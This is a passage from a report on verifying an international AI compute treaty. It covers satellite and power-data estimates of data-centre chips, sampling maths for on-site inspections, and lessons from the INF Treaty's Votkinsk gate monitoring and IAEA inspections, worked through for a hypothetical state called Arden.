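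| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles beside the main hall, without fans | Planned power, if a permit lists their capacity | Some sites have much less backup than peak power |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | How much heat the site can remove | Other equipment can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Box-shaped units with many small fans | How much heat the site can remove | Fans are distinct only in very sharp images |

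Heat can show whether the site is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers, substations and cooling plant shows when a site starts operating, but SatVu sells thermal satellite images and has an interest in saying so. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for the same purpose.

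### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment is especially useful because analysts can count it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that his team often has little direct information about a site's power, but can estimate it from the cooling and then relate it to the amount of compute (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

Epoch AI built its model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers, and estimates how much heat the unit can remove. Two formulas then give the number of chips:

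power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power of each chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The equipment overhead covers the power drawn by computing equipment other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch sets the equipment overhead at 1.74, so a chip rated at 1 kW accounts for 1.74 kW.

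Suppose satellite images of Arden's declared site show 69 chillers, each able to remove 1.5 MW of heat, for a total of 103.5 MW. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the site has about 86 MW for computing. If each chip draws 1 kW and is 2.4 times as fast as an H100, there are about 49,600 chips, or 119,000 H100-equivalents. Arden declared 120,000, so the images support its declaration.

Satellite images and power data can confirm declared computing power only roughly. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Arden, that range runs from 85,000 to 167,000 H100-equivalents, even if the analysts have identified the chip correctly. The images would look the same whether or not the 5,000 H100-equivalents missing from Arden's stock balance were in the declared building.

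The model has done better than this in some checks. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch had only another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. These checks are partly circular, since Epoch adjusted the model to fit some of the same data.

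Cooling capacity can also exceed what the chips use. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Omaha has only about 79 MW of computing power. The seven towers stand at one building, so they either have a lot of spare capacity or also serve other buildings.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to assess, because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

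Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on company reports and its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An inspectorate could make the same comparison in a state that publishes permits and has a free press, but in a secretive state it would have to rely more on the images.

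### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection weakens as a site shrinks. Their figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide it.

| Site | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder |
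| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

A 10 MW site must shed as much heat as several thousand household heaters produce. Cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 MW, so a site of this size may well have them, arranged in tall rows on the ground. A row of towers stands out beside the computing hall, which needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

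Air-cooled chillers are enough for a site with 1,000 H100s. These long boxes sit on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use them too. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, about as rare as cooling towers on smaller buildings, but at this size the cooling no longer looks too big for the building.

A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and their cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. A sharper satellite image wouldn't help identify such a site, because nothing outside it looks unusual. Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures than satellites, but they also capture only the outside, and a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

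Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could not fully rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

These limits restrict what satellites can do in the lowest tier. The small state from the first section uses about half a megawatt to run its 500 H100s. Satellites can't show whether it has 500 chips or 1,000, but they might reveal that it has built a site for 20,000. They would probably miss 800 H100s in an ordinary building, even though that many chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year.

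The limits also depend on power rather than compute, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site would hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^25 FLOP in a week instead of a month. Even with equally good satellites, the largest site that could go undetected would have four times the compute.

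### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW comes from one test, by Joshua Clymer in 2025. Clymer built an image classifier to label buildings as data centres or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many data centres the test included. If there were 20 above 10 MW and the classifier found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, the upper bound would be 3%. Four small sites are also too few to draw much of a conclusion from, because a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

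The test also doesn't show that detection begins to fail at 10 MW. The largest site the classifier missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 MW and 10 MW, so the real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and is not a lower bound on what observers could detect. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

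They also give no false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labelled as data centres. Suppose an inspectorate used the classifier to scan a million buildings in a state with 50 large data centres. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of the other buildings, analysts would have to check about 10,000 false leads to find the 50 real sites.

A 10 MW data centre is much easier to recognise in a satellite image than to find by searching a whole country. Groups that track data centres mostly look at larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. It concluded that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and work better for following construction at a known site. Epoch AI warns that it could miss many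 sites below 100 MW, which together might hold a significant amount of compute.

Epoch AI's coverage gives a rough idea of how much a search can find. Its *AI Data Centers* database covered 75 sites in August 2026. By 3 December, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. Epoch looks mainly for the largest data centres, and many of their owners advertise them, so an inspectorate shouldn't treat 46% as its chance of finding a hidden site.

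### Electricity records

Analysts can also search for data centres using power data. A data centre draws a large load that varies little between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when they are empty. An analyst with a utility's records could list every customer with a flat load above a chosen size and check each one against the state's declaration.

But many other customers have flat loads. At 10 MW they include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. At 1 MW they also include hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, the load of 100 H100s, the United States alone has millions of customers that look similar.

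By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Most of these data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish them from AI data centres. Comparing images with electricity records could quickly rule out a paper mill, but an ordinary data centre might look like an AI data centre in both.

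Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and electricity records are independent, so using both narrows the list of suspected sites more than using either alone. For example, a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse may use far too much power for one. But a small site has both a small load and small cooling units, so both methods will tend to fail at the sizes where an inspectorate most needs a second method.

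Inspectors also need more cooperation to use electricity records than to use satellites. An outsider can sometimes estimate a site's power supply by looking at its substations, but the utility has to hand over its customer records before anyone can search them. If the government controls the utility, inspectors would be relying on the government they were checking to provide those records.

A utility willing to share data can greatly help analysts estimate a site's power supply from satellite images, as it did for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The local utility published an annotated satellite image that labelled one substation as 8 MW and a planned second one as 150 MW. Later images showed a third, about the same size as the second, so analysts could infer that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's figures broadly confirmed this, according to the Federation of American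 Scientists. Epoch's estimate from the cooling equipment alone was much wider, at 200 to 500 MW.

A treaty could ask every member's utilities to report new connections above, say, 5 MW. The list would be much shorter than full customer records, and the inspectorate could compare it with satellite images of new construction. The list would not help with sites that existed before the treaty began, or with a state that left a connection off it.

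### Inside a known building

Satellites cannot show whether a known data centre of any size, even a gigawatt site, is following the rules. Arden's cluster could perform 10^25 operations in under two and a half days. The images would show the same building with its fans running whether the cluster spent those days training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify what chips are doing from their power use, even with on-site sensors, when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer. A satellite or a monthly electricity bill provides far less detail than those sensors would.

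Outsiders often can't tell who is using the chips either, because cloud companies keep many rental contracts secret. Epoch's entry for the Omaha site lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. If the treaty allowed one developer to do a large run but not another, and both rented the same building, inspectors couldn't tell from images which of them was using it.

Limits on things that can be observed from outside are easier to check. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI's permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. If a treaty ordered a site to shut down completely, outsiders could also look for heat, since chips drawing 86 MW give off 86 MW of heat.

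## Making periodic visits

Inspectors who enter Arden's data centre can count its chips instead of inferring the number from the cooling equipment outside. Ansari rates such visits as feasible today, with the strongest precedent of any verification method, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### One inspection, step by step

No treaty yet provides for inspections of data centres, so this procedure combines two proposals. Avellar and Grunewald describe how US officials or accredited auditors could check exported chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker, who later led the RAND working paper, adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors. For this example, Arden's 120,000 H100-equivalents are taken to be 50,000 chips, each 2.4 times as fast as an H100, in 6,250 eight-chip servers.

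The inspectorate first tells Arden that a team is coming. The IAEA used to give 24 hours' notice for inspections at nuclear sites. States that accept its Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, must sometimes admit them within two hours. A day might be long enough for Arden to bring back 500 missing chips, which would fit in 63 servers.

Inspectors also need a floor plan, a list of serial numbers showing which rack holds each chip, delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will escort them. A 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illustrates why they need this information. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an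 assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

When the inspectors arrive, some stay at the exits so that staff can't move undeclared chips out of a hall before the team reaches it. The others compare the building with its floor plan. IAEA inspectors do this by eye and with simple measuring tools, and sometimes use equipment that can detect underground rooms. If Arden's building is 200 metres long but the rooms and walls on the plan add up to 185, the inspectors need to see what is in the other 15 metres. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit during construction, when a hidden room is easier to spot.

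The team then counts the racks, picks serial numbers at random from Arden's list and asks to see those chips. This tests whether the declared chips are there, but it can't reveal chips that Arden left off the list. To find those, inspectors have to choose servers in the hall and look them up on the list. They also check rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

Because labels are easy to forge, Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining them for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity with a cryptographic key. They suggest using serial numbers for screening and the key for confirmation, since checking the key takes longer.

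Inspectors can seal anything that should stay closed until they return. Each seal has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 of them, according to a source that Scher and colleagues quote. In Arden's stock balance, 10,000 H100-equivalents were awaiting installation. Inspectors could count those chips and seal the storeroom. If the seal was intact at the next visit, they wouldn't need to recount them.

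Seals work less well on running servers, because technicians have to open the servers for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, Arden would replace about 225 of its chips a year, and technicians would have a legitimate reason to break a seal each time.

The inspectors also trace the network cables, since an undeclared link to another site could let the two sites share a training run. They see the wiring only on the day of the visit, so a technician could add a cable after they leave. Sealing unused network ports would make that harder to hide.

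Finally, the team writes a report. It lists the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, Arden's explanations, and the follow-up the team recommends, and it includes photographs marked with the time and place.

### How many chips to check

Reading all 50,000 serial numbers would be slow, and testing every chip for tampering would be slower still. Random sampling avoids most of this work. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or swapped and inspectors check n of them at random, then:

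chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one problem. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, and the last column of the table uses this estimate. That pace includes looking for physical tampering. Reading serial numbers alone would be much faster.

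| Share missing or swapped | Chips affected at Arden's site | Checks for a 95% chance | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 29 | 7 |
| 1% | 500 | 300 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 3,000 | 750 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detecting a gap is three divided by the missing fraction. The size of the stock barely matters unless it is small, so 300 checks would also give that chance of detecting a 1% gap among the large state's two million chips. But 1% of that stock is 20,000 chips. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 800, enough to perform 10^25 operations in a year if they were H100s, inspectors would have to check about 7,500.

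*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a study of random audits, shows the same pattern. An audit that checks each item with a probability of 10% has a better than 99% chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10% chance of selecting the bad item when there is only one. The auditor still has to recognise that something is wrong with a selected item.

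Inspectors can also weaken a sample if they save time by opening only 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each, or 304 chips in total. If Arden had replaced whole servers with replicas, as in the Super Micro case, this would amount to only 38 separate checks, and the chance of finding a 1% gap would fall from 95% to 32%. The 300 chips should therefore come from 300 different servers.

The interruptions seem tolerable. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced all of the world's output. Even then, inspections would reduce that output by about 0.006%, roughly three times his estimate for interruptions at nuclear plants. He warns that these calculations are very rough.

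### When to visit

To catch a breach in progress, at least one visit has to fall within it. If visits come at random, the chance depends on v, the average number of visits a year, and t, the length of the breach in years:

chance of a visit during the breach = 1 − e^(−v × t)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. For a 90-day breach and four visits a year, v × t is 4 × 90/365, or 0.99, which gives a chance of 63%.

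| Average visits a year | 7-day breach | 30-day breach | 90-day breach | One-year breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| 4 | 7% | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 18 | 29% | 77% | 99% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that a visit is equally likely on any day, however recently the last one took place. With an average of one visit a year, some years will therefore have none and others two or more. If the rule were exactly one visit per calendar year, Arden would know after a March visit that inspectors would not return that year.

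Visits on known dates are even easier to evade. Four evenly spaced visits a year are about 91 days apart, so Arden could fit a 90-day breach between two of them. Monthly visits on fixed dates would always fall within a 90-day breach, but Arden could pause a forbidden run whenever inspectors were due.

Random visits have a weakness too, because chance can leave long gaps. Even at twelve a year, about one 90-day period in twenty has no visit. An inspectorate could limit the gaps by visiting once every calendar month on a secret day. No gap would then last much longer than two months, so every 90-day breach would include a visit. But after a visit early in the month, Arden would know that there would be no more until the next month.

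### Inspecting by video

An inspectorate could save travel and labour by checking some sites remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to do this. Auditors could use fixed cameras in the data centre or direct a staff member who carries a camera through it. In a third option, the auditor names a few chips, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or similar office.

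The table uses their ratings for access and effectiveness. They rate on-site inspections as a single method, so scheduled and unannounced visits have the same ratings.

| Method | Cost | Access required | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | High | Invasive | High | The host can prepare |
| Unannounced visit | High | Invasive | High | The host may delay entry |
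| Fixed cameras | Lower | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium | Fake or staged video |
| Directed video tour | Lower | Relatively invasive | Medium | Staff control the camera |
| Random return of chips | Lower for inspectors | Relatively invasive | High | Convincing replicas |

Faked video is a serious concern because AI can now generate false footage of a compliant hall in real time. Auditors could ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. They could also require cameras that cryptographically sign their footage, with each camera in view of another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

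Their ratings reflect the two researchers' judgement, not tests, and concern whether chips exported to companies are where they should be. A treaty inspectorate faces a harder task, since a host government can control the staff, the telephone lines and the road to the site. The Super Micro case, in which the suspects allegedly staged a physical inspection, also casts some doubt on the "high" rating for on-site visits. An unannounced visit would have given the suspects less time to set up the replicas. That is a good reason to prefer unannounced visits, although the ratings don't distinguish them from announced ones.

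Remote checks are still useful between visits. For example, inspectors could examine a site in person once a year and hold a video tour every month at short notice. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding security cameras and controls at the perimeter if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch someone moving chips.

### New START's 18 inspections

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia suggests how many visits rival powers might accept. It allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, limited to specific tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. Both sides used all 18 in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

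Some New START inspections worked much like a check of serial numbers. The two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could then choose one missile at short notice and compare it with the list. The host didn't know which missile they would choose, so any false entry could have been discovered.

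Eighteen visits a year would be plenty for Arden's single site, but few for the large state's 40 data centres. If inspectors visited a different site each time, they would reach 45% of the sites in a year. They would have only about an 11% chance of visiting any given site during a 90-day breach there. Checking 300 chips per visit would produce 5,400 checks, but these wouldn't be a random sample of the country's chips. If all 20,000 missing chips came from one data centre, there would be a 55% chance that inspectors never went there that year.

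New START also shows how easily inspections can stop. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the two countries suspended visits in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, when American inspectors could no longer check. *After New START* (2026) points out that satellites can't give the United States the same confidence as inspections. A long suspension would be even riskier under a compute treaty, since a large site can complete a forbidden run in days.

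### What the chips did between visits

Periodic visits provide strong evidence of whether chips are where a state declared them, but weak evidence of what those chips have computed. Inspectors can notice a missing chip on any visit before it is returned, but they can miss a training run if it finishes between visits, or if the operator pauses it and loads an approved model during the inspection.

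The chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance that a visit happens during it, times the chance that the sample includes an affected chip, times the chance that inspectors recognise the problem. The following two examples assume an average of four random visits a year to Arden.

In the first, Arden moves 500 chips to a hidden building and leaves replicas in their place. The 500 chips would need about eight months to perform 10^25 operations, and the chance of a visit in that time is 93%. If inspectors check 300 chips, which gives a 95% chance of including a replica, and recognise a replica 90% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 80%. This assumes that inspectors who fail to recognise the replicas once would fail every time. If each visit offered a fresh chance of detection, the figure would be about 90%.

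In the second, Arden uses all 50,000 chips at the declared site and reaches the same total in under two and a half days. The sample is certain to include an affected chip, but the chance of a visit during the run is only 2.6%. If inspectors would recognise the run one time in five, the overall chance of detection is about 0.5%. Monthly visits would raise it to about 1.5%.

The first result also depends on Arden taking the chips from its declared stock, since inspectors wouldn't notice the absence of chips it had never declared. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald note that its reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme there.

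Inspectors can learn something about past use by talking to staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government might otherwise prevent employees from contacting the inspectorate. A technician could describe a run that ended months ago, but might not dare to with a government escort in the room.

Inspectors can also use records, although the operator can falsify its own. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs on the chips themselves to detect unauthorised training. Shavit proposes that chips record digital fingerprints of part of the model at random moments. Inspectors could later read these and compare them with the owner's account of the run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, examining about 770 chips a year would then give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. That calculation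 depends on logs that chips already in use don't keep, and it covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

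## Stationing inspectors on site

Suppose Arden uses its whole declared site for a forbidden run of two and a half days, and inspectors who are present during such a run recognise it only one time in five. Inspectors who visit four times a year have only about a 0.5% chance of catching it, because they are almost never there. Resident inspectors are there for the whole run, which raises the chance to 20%. Since they can't spend any more time on site, they would need another way to tell what the chips are computing to do better than that.

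Resident inspectors are more useful when a breach involves moving equipment. To replace 500 chips with replicas, Arden would have to get 63 servers out and 63 fakes in past the inspectors. Repairs could hide the swap, since the site replaces about 225 chips a year, or four or five a week. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. It also requires states to give 14 days' notice before they move any AI chips, and it lets inspectors watch the move. A visiting team would have to return almost every week to do the same work.

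Resident inspectors also make cameras and seals more useful. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. But if a camera in Arden's hall stops sending images, remote inspectors know only that they have lost the picture, while a resident can go and look. Repairs break seals every week, so a team that visited every three months might find more than fifty broken seals, each with a plausible explanation. A resident could attend each repair, check the new chip's serial number and reseal the server.

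Finally, resident inspectors can confirm that switched-off chips stay off. If Arden's whole site is supposed to be off, the 3.6 MW that 5,000 H100-equivalents need would be obvious on the meter, and inspectors could walk through the halls to find the warm racks. While the site is running, ordinary variation in use would hide that much power.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty also gave each side the right to monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants continuously for 13 years (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987).

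Soviet negotiators designated Votkinsk, near the Urals, as the plant the Americans could watch because it had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the similar SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a US government history, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister. The United States had no equivalent plant, so the Soviets watched a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

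Each side could post up to 30 inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the first American team reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 and began patrolling the plant's 4.7 km perimeter and watching the gate in shifts of four. In Utah, Soviet inspectors walked a two-mile fence around a working plant with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week. At first they checked large cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod.

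Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what inspectors could do with each kind of vehicle leaving the plant.

| Vehicle leaving Votkinsk | What the Americans could do |
|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile | Weigh and measure it, then let it go |
| Large and heavy enough, but declared to hold no large missile | Look inside; the Soviets had to show that any large container held no banned missile |
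| Declared to hold a large missile | Weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents; look inside a canister eight times a year |

The plant could have no more than two other exits, which the Americans monitored with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency. The Americans picked the eight canisters at random, so the Soviets couldn't predict which missiles the Americans would see.

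The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could scan a railcar. The Soviets had to approve its design and procedures, and it still wasn't in use by February 1990, 19 months after the inspectors arrived. The Americans declared it ready that month, but Soviet officials disagreed, citing the storage of its magnetic tapes, its operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came through the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused. The two sides moved the railcar into a nearby building and watched it for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets opened the canister at the American commander's request, then took the missile away without a scan. Two more missiles left the same day after manual checks, over American objections.

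Accounts differ on how serious the dispute was. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried about how X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal. The factory also faced fines for late delivery, which the Soviets put at $27,000. Lifflander writes that the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation. In the US government history, also on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the American commander declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, and the US Secretary of State lodged a formal protest. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures. Scanning began by the end of March.

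Under the INF Treaty, the Americans had a right to X-ray images for almost two years before they had a machine that both sides accepted. In the meantime, they could open a few canisters. A compute treaty would need a similar fallback, such as a right to have a hall switched off when its cameras or sensors fail. It would also need a forum for settling technical arguments, like the INF Treaty's joint commission. According to the US State Department, the parties to that treaty had amended their working procedures 16 times by the time inspections ended in May 2001.

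Baker found no known major failures in the INF verification system, but there were few known attempts at serious violations, so the system was rarely tested. The gate teams could check only what left the two plants, so they could not have seen a missile that the Soviets assembled elsewhere, just as resident inspectors at Arden's declared site could not see a hidden site. The inspectors left in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russian noncompliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

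### Inside a plutonium plant

The IAEA puts inspectors inside the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which is designed to separate up to about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. Under the IAEA's square-root formula, a plant of that size must accept up to about 2,700 man-days of routine inspection a year, enough for seven inspectors every day.

Inspectors need to be inside the plant because much of the plutonium is dissolved in liquid that flows through pipes and tanks, and they can't count it at a gate. They follow the material with cameras and automatic instruments, and the IAEA and the Japanese authorities analyse samples in a shared laboratory at the site. But a small measurement error at a plant this size can hide several bombs' worth of plutonium, so inspectors also look for unusual operations, such as an unexpected transfer between tanks.

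A large data centre resembles Rokkasho more than Votkinsk, since the activity inspectors care about happens inside and may never produce anything they could stop at the gate. But unlike inspectors at Rokkasho, who can sample the liquid, resident inspectors in a data hall can't tell what a rack is calculating by looking at it.

### What Article VII would require

Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft applies the idea to AI chips. States would accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use at every declared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The inspectorate could use:

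- inspectors in the building
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- features on the chips themselves
- the operator's declarations of its workloads, which the inspectorate could check by re-running some of them.

If these methods can't give enough assurance that chips are complying, the state must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that they stay off. An operator who obstructs the inspectors therefore loses the use of the hardware. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably exploit security flaws in current technology to get around remote monitoring. Until the technology improves, they expect a state to need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown.

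The web version, *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has nearly the same list. The paper adds a power to disable chips remotely if the inspectorate can't verify compliance, and specifies that sensitive sites might give foreign inspectors less physical access and use more automated checks.

Neither version limits continuous verification to states with a lot of compute. The same article covers a cluster of 17 H100s and one of 100,000, although the inspectorate can vary its methods and might, for instance, monitor a former frontier training site more closely. A graded system would be more selective and might station resident inspectors only at the largest sites of top-tier states.

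Continuous verification also becomes impractical if a state has too many sites. Scher and colleagues would let the inspectorate order states to consolidate their chips, and suggest that every cluster be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Belmar, which has 160,000 H100-equivalents spread over 80 sites, might have to move them into a few buildings. The owners could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would make it easier for other states to disable the chips. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it could deter cheating, but Belmar's government might see it as a reason not to sign.

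The paper cites domestic precedents for stationing officials permanently in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. These examples show that businesses can operate with inspectors on the premises, but in both cases the inspectors work for the business's own government. Inspectors from a rival state would raise much greater security concerns.

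### What a person in the hall can't see

The gate at Votkinsk was a useful checkpoint because a banned missile was a large object with known dimensions, and the Soviets had to move it out of the plant to deploy it. A forbidden AI model is a file, so Arden could train one in the hall and send it out through a network cable without moving any chips. Like a satellite, an inspector standing between the racks could not see what the machines were computing.

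Resident inspectors are therefore much better at catching diversion and tampering than at catching forbidden training. They can notice a missing server, a swapped chip or a new cable. To recognise a forbidden run, they would have to rely on the operator's records, what technicians tell them, or instruments that measure the chips' activity.

One way to reduce this problem is to limit the hardware so that it can't easily do forbidden work. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much higher bandwidth between chips than inference does. If the treaty required slow cables between chips at inference-only sites, resident inspectors could check the cables every day and respond at once if someone added a faster one. But the method would become less effective if developers learned to train over slower links, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into distributed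 training.

Slow cables wouldn't help if the forbidden activity were inference, such as using an existing model to do dangerous research. Scher and colleagues consider the absence of such inference much harder to verify than the absence of new training. In August 2025 they thought this difficulty was manageable because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research very far, but they expected it to grow as models improved.

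### Spies, friendships and trade secrets

An inspector could also be a spy, so the INF protocol set detailed rules to deal with this risk. A state could reject any proposed gate inspector within 20 days. Its escorts examined inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure it served only the inspection. With permission, inspectors could travel up to 50 km from the site for leisure. They had to keep what they learned confidential, even after leaving the job. The American teams that received Soviet inspectors included counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

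These precautions made daily life difficult. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked at Votkinsk from 1991, described 30 people confined to a living area of about 2.5 acres. They had to request permission to leave a day in advance, and the Russians often refused. AI specialists who could earn more elsewhere might not accept such conditions.

Inspectors in a data hall would also be closer to secrets than those outside a missile plant. The draft addresses this at military and intelligence data centres by relying more on automated checks. But a government could plausibly hide a forbidden run at those sites, so the treaty might give up some physical access where it was most useful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for different sites could also seem unfair.

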